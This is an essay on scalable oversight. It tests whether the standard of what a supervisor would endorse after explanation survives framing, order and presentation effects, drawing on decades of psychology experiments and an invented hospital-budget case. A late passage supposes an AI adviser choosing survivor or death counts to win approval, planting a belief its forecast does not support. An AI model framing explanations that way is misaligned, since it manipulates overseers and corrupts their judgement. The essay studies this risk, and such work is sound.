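# Framing, order and presentation effects on endorsement after explanation

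## Endorsement after explanation, and why presentation threatens it

People supervise most AI systems by judging what they produce. This works for a recipe or a short computer program, but much less well for a plan to rebuild a city's power grid, because the supervisor may not know enough engineering to tell a good plan from a bad one that reads well. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check for themselves.

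One proposed standard for such cases is what people would say if they understood. By this standard, the AI system is right to carry out the power-grid plan if the supervisor would approve of it after hearing the best possible explanation, and wrong if she would still object. *Endorsement after explanation* is a person's verdict on an action or answer after someone has explained the reasons for it to her. A *verdict* is her final judgement, which can be endorse, reject or undecided.

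But every explanation has to present its points in some order and word them in some way, for example by giving either the number of people a plan would save or the number it would not. Decades of experiments show that such choices can change people's judgements even when the facts stay the same. If judgements still changed with the presentation after the best explanation anyone could give, there might be no single thing that the supervisor "would endorse", and the standard would give more than one answer to the same question.

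### Judging what people cannot check

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supplying accurate training feedback on tasks "too complex for direct human understanding". Complexity is only part of the problem. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the advantage of AI systems over people probably lies less in computation than in facts about the universe that the systems have learned and people have not. Its example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, probably because it has learned something about the instances that occur in nature. A patient supervisor can check a long calculation line by line, but she cannot check a learned regularity that way, so somebody has to tell her about it.

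This leaves overseers in what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls a "dependency trap". People want AI systems most where expert judgement is unreliable or scarce, yet they need human judgement to be confident the systems are reliable there. Asking the judge for her opinion does not help much, because a judge who believes the system knows more than she does is more likely to defer to it when she should not.

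Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed a definition of alignment that avoids this trap by correcting for the judge's limitations. They gave four reasons why people's direct answers can go wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group. They lack specialist knowledge, such as the details of medicine and law that may determine whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, like how to design the best transit system, need more thinking than one person can do. And some answers depend on the practices of a particular community, which a badly chosen question will miss. Irving and Askell still believed that the idea of a right answer is meaningful in these cases. They imagined a person who has had her biases pointed out in a way that helps her avoid them, has all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long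 as she likes. Alignment could mean "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been removed".

Nobody can carry out that procedure. Endorsement after explanation is a reduced version that a real person could complete. She gets an explanation that contains the knowledge she lacks, most of the long reasoning she would otherwise have to do herself, and a warning about the biases likely to mislead her.

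Related ideas appear in other work. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Paul Christiano describes an AI agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection", and he notes that formalizing this would require defining that phrase. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its AI model Claude should behave, applies a similar test more narrowly, allowing Claude to let people depend on it in ways that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

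Irving and Askell were unsure of their definition. They doubted that reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for the end point of this sort of reflection, has a definite meaning for real people. They quoted the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If such a being existed, every competent way of removing bias and ignorance would uncover the same wants, but without one, two equally careful corrections could leave the same person wanting different things. In response, they called for experiments on people, particularly on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge.

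More detailed accounts of the end point do not remove the worry. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) treats a person's well-considered opinion as the one that stays the same as she takes in new arguments. This leaves open whether it would also stay the same if she heard the same arguments in different words. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes applying to language models the philosophers' method of adjusting particular moral judgements, general principles and background theories until they support one another. In that process, a scientific theory of framing effects could count as a reason to trust some judgement less. That seems right, but when two wordings produce opposite judgements, the theory casts doubt on both and need not favour either.

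### The disease problem

The *content* of an explanation is the facts and reasons it conveys. Its *presentation* is everything that can vary while the content stays fixed: wording, order, starting figures, length, tone and format. A *stable verdict* is one that stays the same across all acceptable presentations of the same content.

The best-known threat to stable verdicts is the *framing effect*, a change in judgement caused by redescribing the same facts in equivalent words. For example, people rate the quality of beef differently depending on whether it is labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". This violates *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions should receive the same judgement. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, state the principle in logical terms, as the requirement that replacing one expression with another that designates the same thing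 should not change whether a person accepts a statement.

The standard demonstration comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, the sure option. Another group of 155 read the same story with the same programmes described differently. Under the first, "400 people will die", while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the sure option.

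Out of 600 people, 200 saved means 400 dead, and the two gambles are equivalent too. Every option averages 200 survivors, so the choice is only between certainty and risk. People may prefer either one, but description invariance requires the same split in both groups, apart from chance variation. The split moved by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

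It also appears when no lives are at stake. The textbook chapter *Laboratory Experiments* describes a 1979 study by the same two psychologists, with about 70 people in each group. One group imagined receiving $1,000 and then chose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. The other group imagined receiving $2,000 and then chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the sure option would leave a person $1,500 richer, and the gamble would leave them either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. In the first group, 84% chose the sure option, compared with 31% in the second.

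Both experiments had a *between-subjects* design, in which different people see different presentations. Nobody in the disease study contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would have taken the sure option under both wordings. Since 72% took it when they read about lives saved, at least half of all respondents would have taken the sure option under that wording and the gamble under the other. The design cannot show which respondents these were or what they would have said on noticing the conflict.

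In a *within-subjects* design, the same person sees all the presentations. Tversky and Kahneman ran one with 205 people and hypothetical gambles. In one version, the player had a 75% chance of being eliminated at once with nothing. If she survived, she would get either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and she had to choose between these before the game began. The other version offered a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The odds are the same in both versions, since 80% of 25% is 20%. In the published tally, 104 of the 205 people answered the two versions inconsistently. Of those, 83 chose the $30 in the two-stage version and the $45 in the other, and 21 did the reverse. Carelessness might cause many switches, but it should cause about as many in each direction. So the effect does not depend on comparing different people.

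None of these respondents had heard an explanation, though. The students in the disease study filled in brief questionnaires in a classroom. Nobody told them why one programme might be better, pointed out that 200 saved and 400 dead describe the same outcome, or invited them to think again. The standard concerns what people endorse after all of that. The 1981 result therefore raises the question of whether verdicts after explanation depend on presentation, but does not settle it.

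The same article contains reasons to expect either answer. In another of its problems, 73% of 150 respondents chose a pair of gambles that was $10 worse than another available pair, whether it won or lost. When the researchers added up the gambles in each pair and showed the totals to a separate group of 86, all of them chose the better pair. The clearer description exposed a mistake, as one would hope an explanation would. The disease problem has no such mistake to expose. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would want their preferences not to depend on the wording and would normally reconsider on discovering that they did, but wrote that in the disease problem "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

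Tversky and Kahneman compared the effect of framing to walking in a mountain range. If one peak looks taller from the valley and another looks taller from the ridge, at least one impression must be wrong, and the walker knows this even if she can't measure them. But mountains have a true height, and Tversky and Kahneman worried about framing because choices may have no such objective measure. The worry is greater for endorsement after explanation, because that standard uses the person's verdict as the measure.

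### The argument in steps

The challenge to the standard has four premises.

1. For a question that a person cannot judge unaided, the right behaviour is what she would endorse after the best available explanation.
2. For some of these questions, several presentations with the same content are equally good, and no other is better.
3. For some of the questions in premise 2, her verdict differs between those presentations.
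4. Nothing else selects one of the presentations as the one that counts.

So for those questions the standard gives no unique answer.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the standard has to reject at least one of its four premises. Premise 1 states the standard, so rejecting it means looking for another. Against premise 2, she can say that there is always a single best explanation, perhaps one that shows the person every wording side by side. She can also deny that the presentations share the same content, if listeners learn something relevant from a speaker's choice of "saved" over "die". Premise 3 is a prediction about people that experiments can test. Premise 4 fails if one presentation has special authority, or if there is a principled way of combining conflicting verdicts.

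A closely related problem arises for philosophical views on which what a person ought to do depends on what an idealised version of her would want. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealising a person yields too many ideal selves to give determinate guidance, and offers a solution that still depends on the person's own point of view. The argument above needs only one ordinary person, with her own memory and intelligence, who could hear the same case in more than one way. If her verdict is already indeterminate, making her wiser might make it determinate, but someone would have to show that it does.

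### A hospital budget, explained twice

An invented case illustrates the premises. A hospital treats 1,000 stroke patients and 1,000 heart-surgery patients a year. The AI system that manages its budget proposes moving £3 million from heart surgery to stroke care. The hospital's director has to approve the plan, but she cannot check the forecast behind it, which draws on records from several hundred other hospitals. So the AI system explains how faster brain scans save stroke patients, why having fewer staff after heart operations leads to more deaths, how uncertain the forecast is, and what the alternatives would cost.

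It could write this explanation in two versions that differ only in how they count the results.

| Version | Stroke patients | Heart-surgery patients |
|---|---|---|
| Counting survivors | 900 become 930, up 3.3% | 960 become 945, down 1.6% |
| Counting deaths | 100 become 70, down 30% | 40 become 55, up 37.5% |

Anyone who knows that each department treats 1,000 people can turn one row into the other by subtraction. Both rows are true and show a net benefit of 15 lives a year, but they leave different impressions. Among survivors, the proportional gain in stroke care is about twice the proportional loss in heart surgery, while among deaths the proportional loss is larger than the gain. Suppose the director would endorse the plan after reading the survivors version and reject it after reading the deaths version, even though she would have read and understood every word in either case.

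She need not have made a logical error either. Gold and List model a person who considers propositions one at a time, starting with a leaning on each. She follows her leaning unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted, in which case she overrules it and accepts what logically follows from her earlier decisions. On this model, a framing effect occurs only if the presentations lead her to consider the propositions in different orders and her leanings contain a hidden inconsistency that makes those orders end in different decisions.

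The director could easily be in this position. Suppose she leans towards accepting both that the hospital should adopt any budget that lowers total deaths and that it should never adopt one that makes heart surgery deadlier. If she reads the survivors version, she thinks of the total first. She accepts the principle about totals, sees that the plan satisfies it, and overrules her unease about the heart patients. The deaths version makes her think first of the 15 extra heart-surgery deaths, so she accepts that the hospital must not make heart surgery deadlier and then has to drop the principle about totals. Her reasoning is valid at every step in both cases. Her two principles conflicted before the AI system wrote anything, and which one she gives up depends on the presentation.

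The obvious remedy is to show her both rows and point out the conflict, and this may well work. She may decide that lives count equally whichever department they are in, and endorse the plan however anyone describes it afterwards. In that case the fuller explanation was better than either of the short ones, premise 2 is false of this question, and the standard has a unique answer. She may instead find both principles compelling and settle for whichever row she read last, in which case the argument succeeds. We cannot tell which is more likely by thinking about an invented director, or from the classroom questionnaires.

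### How far the argument reaches

The conclusion applies only to questions on which the verdict changes between equally good presentations. If the AI system found a budget that lowered deaths in both departments at no extra cost, the director would presumably endorse it in either version, and the standard would work as intended. It is unknown how common the questions with changing verdicts are. Tversky and Kahneman described their effects as "large and systematic, although by no means universal", but they chose their problems to illustrate reversals, so their percentages are little evidence of how often ordinary decisions would reverse.

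The standard can rule out most of what an AI system might do, even if it does not decide between two or three remaining options because the verdict on them shifts with the description. For example, a budget that raised deaths in both departments and cost more would fail under any honest description.

The argument also doesn't imply that the AI system must pick one of those options by itself. Irving and Askell expected some disagreement between people to survive even ideal reflection. When a question depends on such disagreement, they wanted an AI system to choose something reasonable from every side's point of view, or to return the question to people for more deliberation, and they hoped that inaction would usually be a safe fallback. The same advice could extend to a person who disagrees with herself, but it suits some decisions better than others. The hospital has to spend its money on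 something, and the director's forecast implies that leaving the budget alone while she thinks it over would result in 15 more deaths a year.

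## When two explanations have the same content

The two versions of the hospital director's explanation are arithmetically equivalent, since if 930 of 1,000 patients survive, 70 die. That is not enough for premise 2, which holds that several presentations with the same content can be equally good. A defender of the standard may reply that "930 survive" and "70 die" differ in content, because the director learns something from which one the AI system chose to write. If she does, her two verdicts are responses to different information, and it is not strange for a standard to give different answers to people who know different things.

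This reply works well against many of the classic framing experiments but much less well against explanations, because whoever writes an explanation can state outright what its wording would otherwise only imply.

### Three grades of sameness

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each entails the other, as "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" do. Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing effects and rationality* that every meaningful statement has infinitely many logical equivalents. For instance, a cup that is a quarter full is also twice as full as a cup that is an eighth full. Logical equivalence is easy to check, and most framing research relies on it.

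*Sameness of meaning* is stricter. Two phrases mean the same if a speaker can swap one for the other in a longer sentence without changing what the sentence means. "Six eggs" and "half a dozen eggs" usually pass. "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" fail, because a doctor can put "fortunately" before the first but not the second.

Two descriptions are *information equivalent* when a listener can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Suppose the law makes every hospital publish survival rates and never death rates. A patient who reads "85% survive" on the official form learns only the survival rate, since the hospital would have used that wording however bad the rate was. If a doctor who could have given either rate tells her that 85% survive, she may also learn something from the doctor's choice of wording. So the same two sentences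 can be information equivalent in one conversation and not in another. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, draws a similar distinction between the standing meaning of a sentence and what a speaker conveys by uttering it.

Premise 2 needs information equivalence, because a fact that the director can soundly infer from the wording is part of the content.

### How a choice of words carries information

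Speakers choose among many true descriptions, and their choice depends partly on knowledge or beliefs that the listener lacks. A listener familiar with how speakers choose can infer from the wording what the speaker knows, and she should take it into account if it bears on her decision. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*.

Sher and McKenzie argue that two statements can entail each other and still reasonably affect a listener's decision differently. They accept that whatever follows from one statement follows from the other, but the listener also learns which statement the speaker made. A patient whose doctor says "85% survive" knows that her doctor said this, which is not equivalent to her doctor having said "15% die".

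The standard illustration is a cup with water up to the halfway line. Speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full, and listeners who hear "half empty" tend to infer that it was. In an experiment that Fisher recounts, people read that Mary had left her kitchen, come back to find a glass's contents changed, and described the glass. 80% guessed that it had been full before when she called it half empty, compared with 50% when she called it half full.

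The habit extends to neutral words. Sher and McKenzie asked people to roll a die with black and white faces six times and describe the outcome. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black face reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People seem to mention whatever is more common than they expected.

Wording can convey an opinion too. In an older experiment, people playing research supervisors gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50, although the two records are identical. Sher and McKenzie later asked people to report a team's record to a supervisor. Half had read about a brilliant team whose successes were revolutionary, and half about an utterly incompetent team with the same success rate. Those who had read about the brilliant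 team were much more likely to give the number of successes rather than failures. A supervisor who hears about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker admires the team, so giving it more money is not necessarily a mistake.

Suppose doctors are more likely to talk about survival when a new treatment beats the usual one than when it doesn't. Then, by Bayes' rule, a patient should think the new treatment is more likely to be better after hearing "85% survive" than after hearing "15% die".

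For some numbers, one can borrow the habits of students in a game that Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, ran with 73 pairs. One player described a cup as so much "full" or so much "empty", and the other had to guess whether it was fuller or emptier than a hidden cup. Both earned a point if the guess was right. Speakers chose "full" in 76% of trials when their cup was the fuller of the two and in 27% when it was the emptier. Suppose that doctors talk about survival at the same rates, and that the patient starts out thinking C as likely as not. Then

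P(C | "85% survive") = (0.76 × 0.5) / (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) ≈ 0.74.

Out of 100 treatments that are better than the usual one and 100 that are worse, doctors would describe 76 of the better ones and 27 of the worse ones by their survival rates. So 74% of the treatments described by survival rate are better than the usual one, compared with 25% (24 of 97) of those described by death rate. A patient who reasons correctly would be 49 percentage points more confident in the treatment if she heard its survival rate than if she heard its death rate. The exact rates are only a rough guide, because when Leong reversed the guessing question and asked players whether the hidden cup was the fuller one, pairs were just as likely to settle on the opposite code.

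The calculation also assumes that the patient doesn't know how well the usual treatment works. If the doctor also tells her that 80% of patients survive with it, she knows that the new one is better, whichever words the doctor used.

Two basketball experiments support this diagnosis. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judged a player more valuable when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how a typical player shoots. A third group read both percentages, alongside a guess from someone in the second group. Nobody in the third group saw a one-sided description, but they still valued the player more if the guess came from someone who had read "made", so the guesses alone were enough to reproduce the effect. In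 the other experiment, the effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what typical shooting looks like. On a medical question, framing affected these same people as much as everyone else.

So a good part of this kind of framing effect comes from a missing comparison, which an explanation can supply.

### Whether the disease frames were ever equivalent

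The disease problem is harder to explain this way. Nobody disputes that the effect occurs, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 such experiments, in which 63% of people chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as gains and 41% when they were described as losses.

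Leakage may not account for the gap, because each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths. If "saved" signals the speaker's optimism, it does so for both the sure programme and the gamble, but it would have to favour the sure programme to justify the usual choices. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend framing effects as often rational, concede that nobody has established that leakage is relevant here.

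Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of the two programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described its outcome in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This is suggestive, but people tended to describe the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die" whatever their preference, so the result does not show what a speaker conveys by using "saved" throughout.

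Others have argued that the two versions of the problem were never equivalent. Anton Kühberger first objected in 1995 that the sure option, "200 people will be saved", leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both of its outcomes. When he added to the sure option that the other 400 would not be saved, the effect disappeared. It disappeared again in a 2001 study by James Druckman, whose sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". As Kühberger notes, Druckman had added both the missing number and the opposite word, "die", so it is unclear which removed the effect.

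David Mandel objects that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will. On that reading, the sure programme guarantees at least 200 survivors in one version and at least 400 deaths in the other. It would then be sensible to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Bart Geurts argues that the two phrases differ in meaning, because saying you are glad that 200 people will be saved is different from saying you are glad that 400 will die. He therefore sees no reason to demand that people respond to them identically.

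McKenzie and colleagues think these criticisms have limited force, even though their own defence of framing effects, which rests partly on people lacking a complete ranking of the options, could accommodate them. The "at least" reading is implausible for money, because someone who can have another $500 for certain does not suppose that she might get $700, and yet the preference reversal appears with money too. Fisher adds that other psychologists have failed to confirm Mandel's results. McKenzie and colleagues also find it unclear why the difference in meaning that Geurts identifies should matter if it gives the listener no relevant information. This seems right for the purposes of premise 2. "Fortunately" goes with one phrase and not the other, but that fact about English doesn't help anyone choose a programme.

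Neither reply deals with the omission, but recent experiments do. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) covers 81 variants of the effect. In each version of the problem, the description of an option could contain only the good news, only the bad news ("400 people will not be saved") or both. Depending on the combination, the usual effect can grow, vanish or reverse, so Kühberger was right that incomplete descriptions matter. Yet people's choices still differed between the two versions when every option was fully described. Because this result was surprising and only 97 people had made the relevant choices, DeKay repeated the experiment in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026). Of the 1,697 participants, 477 chose between fully described options, and the effect appeared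 again.

Mandel's reading can explain little here. If 600 people are at risk, and at least 200 will be saved and at least 400 will not, then exactly 200 will be saved. The complete versions also state every outcome. They still differ in whether the text is about saving people or about people dying, but it is hard to see what a reader could learn about the programmes from that. Someone may still find that the wording conveys some information about them, but until then these versions are among the best candidates for two presentations with the same content and different effects. However, they come from a short questionnaire that didn't explain the reasons on either side.

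### What belongs to the content of an explanation

Researchers distinguish descriptions that are at least logically equivalent from *emphasis framing*, in which a speaker highlights some considerations over others. In an example Kühberger takes from Druckman, a politician can present government assistance to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. These are different reasons, so description invariance does not apply. By one count that Kühberger cites, about 60% of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007 were about emphasis and about 20% were about equivalent descriptions. Much of what is called framing research is therefore not evidence for premise 2.

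Most differences there could be between two explanations of the hospital budget are also differences in content. If the AI system leaves out the thinner staffing after heart operations, it removes a reason against the plan. If it tells the story of a stroke patient who walked home instead of a heart patient who died on an understaffed ward, it gives the director a different fact to think about. Its choice of which arguments to include also changes the content. Emphasis is less clear-cut, since an explanation with four paragraphs on brain scans and one line on staffing may omit nothing, but the director would reasonably take the amount of space as a sign of importance. Where such choices change her verdict, a defender of the standard can say that one explanation was worse than the other, or that a fuller one would be better than both.

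This leaves word choice, sequence and layout, and even these can convey a message. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 US adults a short report on research that had found girls and boys equally good at maths. In one version, three statements compared girls with boys, as in "girls do just as well as boys", and the other version swapped the two groups. The statements are logically equivalent, but the group named second sounds like the standard the other has reached. Participants then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Of those who did not cite these statements as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys came second and 35% when girls did. Among the larger group who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who scored higher on a separate test of inferring what such sentences imply were more likely to choose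 whichever group came second, which suggests that many of them were responding to an implied claim.

One can test whether a difference in wording is a difference in content by listing what a sensible listener might infer from the choice, then adding each item to both versions, as either a statement or a denial. The director might infer from the deaths version of the budget that her hospital loses unusually many heart patients, or that the AI system has misgivings about the plan. Both versions would therefore include the statements that 40 deaths per 1,000 heart operations is normal for a hospital of this kind and that the system recommends the plan. The director could then infer little more from whether the budget counts survivors or deaths.

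This is why leakage does not rescue the standard. If the wording conveys something relevant that the explanation doesn't state, a better explanation would state it, and premise 2 is only about the best explanations. If the explanation does state it, the two versions no longer differ in what they convey. Leakage would defeat premise 2 only if the leaked information were relevant and could be inferred from the wording but not stated directly. It is hard to think of an example, except perhaps a motive the speaker wants to hide.

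Premise 2 still requires that no third presentation, such as one with both rows of the table side by side, is better. Whether that holds depends on what people do once they have seen both rows.

### When the speaker is an AI system

Suppose the director knows that an AI system decided to count survivors. What the director can infer from this, if anything, depends on how the system decides. The patient's calculation depended on how much more often doctors talk about survival when a treatment is good than when it is bad. A system that has learned the habits of human writers might show a similar difference, though somebody would have to measure it. If the developer has set the system to count survivors every time, there is no difference, and the director should infer nothing from the choice.

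She should also infer nothing about the budget from the choice of wording if the system picks whichever version is more likely to win her approval, because it would choose the same wording for a bad plan as for a good one. The choice suggests that the system predicted she would be less likely to approve the other version.

People do not seem to make these adjustments reliably. Leong asked 439 students to imagine they were recruiting for a basketball team. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report a player's shots as made or missed, and others read that a computer had chosen at random. A random choice carries no information, but both groups rated the player higher when they read about the shots he had made, and Leong detected no difference between the groups in the size of the effect.

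A conflict of interest changed how people chose and interpreted the words. In the second round of Leong's cup game, speakers earned a point for each *wrong* guess. They said "full" 58% of the time when their cup was the fuller one and 60% when it was the emptier, and at those rates the patient's 74% would drop to 49%. Listeners adapted too, guessing "fuller" 51% of the time after hearing "full" and 50% after hearing "empty", compared with 76% and 33% when the players were on the same side. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found much the same in six experiments with 1,211 people. Framing effects consistently shrank when the speaker was a competitor, but only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording.

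An AI adviser doesn't choose its words at random and isn't a declared opponent, so the director will probably read them as she would a colleague's and infer what a colleague would have meant. If the system reported the number of survivors only because earlier users approved more plans when it did, she may come away with a belief about the budget that nobody stated and the forecast does not support.

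## Whether framing effects survive explanation and second thoughts

*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that people are typically puzzled to learn that they have answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. Even after rereading both versions, they still want the sure programme when the text is about saving lives and the gamble when it is about losing them, yet they also want to give the same answer both times. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that framing effects "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors". Unlike a miscalculation, the conflicting answers keep their appeal after someone points out the inconsistency.

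Even if people do react like this, premise 3 could be true or false. Premise 3 is that for some questions, a person's verdict differs between equally good presentations. Someone who wants to be consistent might settle on one programme and keep to it however the problem is worded, or she might keep changing her answer with the wording. She might also end up undecided under both wordings, which would be a stable verdict but not much use to an AI system waiting for approval.

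Kahneman and Tversky reported no data on whether framing effects survive explanation. McKenzie and colleagues found only anecdotes in the pair's work, with no count of how many people they had questioned afterwards or how many of those thought they had made an error. The gap matters because Kahneman wrote in 2000 that he and Tversky had come to let the decision maker judge whether two problems are really the same, "after due consideration of both problems". This is close to using endorsement after explanation to decide what counts as a framing effect.

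### What people say about their own inconsistency

In Frisch's *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (1989), 31 psychology students answered nine pairs of problems on a computer, never seeing both members of a pair in a row. Then they looked at each pair together and said whether the two situations called for the same treatment. On the disease problem, 65% had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the versions called for different treatment. The students answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so some of the differences may have been slight.

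Other pairs had the opposite result. Most students expected to play more tennis with a painful elbow if they had paid $300 to join a club, and 73% said that the payment should make a difference. Economists usually call this a mistake, since the money is gone either way. Frisch reserved the term "true framing effect" for cases like the disease problem, where people treat two versions differently but then say they shouldn't. She added that a true framing effect raises the question of which way of looking at the problem is right.

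Frisch's larger study of 1993 gave Kahneman and Tversky less support. As McKenzie and colleagues report, she asked people who had shown a framing effect on the disease problem whether the two versions should be treated alike. In one experiment 69% said yes and in another 47% did, so between 31% and 53% did not regard their different answers as an error. The equivalent figure in the 1989 study was at most about 15%, even if everyone who favoured different treatment had also answered differently. These results differ so much on the same problem that I would not put much trust in any one of them. People may have no firm view about whether they ought to be consistent, in which case their answer could depend on how a researcher asks.

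Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, found in three experiments that framing effects appear even when the same person reads both versions without filler questions or a delay between them. Researchers have often added these precautions because they assumed the effects would vanish if people noticed that the versions match. Aczel and colleagues thought their results fitted best with accounts on which the two versions are not really the same question.

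### Whether thinking harder helps

A good explanation makes people think, so it would help the standard if thinking weakened framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested this with 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems. Each student saw only one version of a problem. Half had to write down the reasons for their choices, and all of them filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking.

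All seven problems produced the usual framing effect. In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. Neither writing down reasons nor enjoying thinking made the effects reliably smaller. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 statistical interactions for such a reduction, and the only significant one showed the opposite. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the wording had a clear effect only on students who had to give reasons.

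A student who sees only the version about lives saved and thinks hard about it is still thinking about lives saved. She can find good reasons for the sure programme, but nothing on the page prompts her to look for the reasons she would have noticed if she had read about deaths.

In their other experiment, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. This time thoughtfulness made a difference, with 79% of those who scored high on the questionnaire giving the same answer twice, compared with 65% of those who scored low. But the wording of the version they read first affected both groups equally. LeBoeuf and Shafir concluded that thoughtful people are more consistent but no less susceptible to framing.

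A person can therefore give consistent answers and still have chosen them because of the version she read first. The published percentages allow a rough check on how often this happened. In their first answers, 25% of students chose the gamble when the problem described lives saved and 57% when it described deaths, a gap of 32 points. Over the whole experiment, about 21% of students switched in the direction the wording predicts and 7% in the reverse direction, so the gap averaged 14 points across first and second answers. For the two gaps to average 14, the gap in second answers must have been about −4 points, meaning that students who read the version about deaths second chose the gamble slightly less often than students who read the version about lives saved second.

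The two groups ended up with nearly the same totals, whichever version they started with. That is encouraging for the standard, but it does not show that each student would have reached the same verdict in either order. Some students kept their first answer, and others went along with the latest wording. These habits push a group's total in opposite directions, so they can cancel out even if many individual verdicts depend on the order.

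Other studies of whether giving reasons helps have had mixed results. Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley found in 1991 that asking for reasons removed the framing effect in the disease problem, and Winston Sieck and Frank Yates found in 1997 that it reduced the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir doubted these results, pointing out that Sieck and Yates had made people spend 50 minutes on a problem before choosing, and that an 18-point difference between the wordings remained even then. Hurrying people seems to increase the effect, according to *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*.

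Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, in *Framing, Fast and Slow*, tested the effects of answering speed and side-by-side presentation in one experiment. Their 1,846 participants took part in two sessions at least a day apart and answered both versions of six kinds of problem. One problem asked how healthy a man is if he gets 80% of his calories from non-dessert foods, and its other version said that he gets 20% from desserts. Some participants had to answer fast, some had to answer slowly, and a control group had neither requirement. About half the participants saw one version of each problem in each session, while the rest saw both versions on the same screen.

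When the versions came on different days, slow participants were more consistent than fast ones, but no more consistent than the control group. This suggests that people who are left alone already think about as much as is useful. Seeing both versions together did raise consistency. To find out why, Lawson and colleagues ran a separate study varying which version of a gambling problem came first on the page. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the certain option in both versions. They concluded that people anchor on the first version they read and then make their second answer match their first.

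This complicates the remedy suggested for the hospital director, which was to show her the survivors row and the deaths row together. One row has to be on top. If she forms her view from that row and then reads the other in light of it, she will reach a single verdict and feel no conflict, but she might have reached the opposite verdict if the rows had been swapped.

But anchoring probably does not explain all of the consistency. People who were good with numbers, or who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, were more consistent even when a day or more separated the two versions. They may have worked out what the descriptions had in common instead of copying their earlier answer, though Lawson and colleagues did not establish this.

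### Letting people revise their choices

A *reconsideration procedure* shows people their own inconsistent choices and lets them keep or revise their answers. None of the experiments described so far allowed revision. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, ran a particularly thorough reconsideration procedure with 596 Cornell students.

The students made imaginary investments for retirement, with each outcome given as the amount they could spend each year from age 65. All the choices came from one decision tree. At 35, an investor picks a safe or a risky portfolio. If she picks the risky one, chance determines which of two choices she faces at 50, each again between a safe and a risky option. Benjamin and colleagues showed parts of this tree in seven formats, including single decisions, complete plans and bare gambles.

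For example, one plan offered a 50% chance of $150,000 a year and a 50% chance of a further gamble, which would pay $108,000 or $52,000 with equal probability. Another format gave only the final odds, which were 50% for $150,000, 25% for $108,000 and 25% for $52,000. Both formats describe the same prospects. Students compared this plan with a riskier one, which also appeared in both formats. Across all the amounts the researchers used, 25% of students picked one of the two plans in the two-stage format, and 43% picked the same plan in the final-odds format.

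Six principles, each simple enough to need no explanation, required the same choice in two of the formats. With a few further assumptions, these principles amount to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

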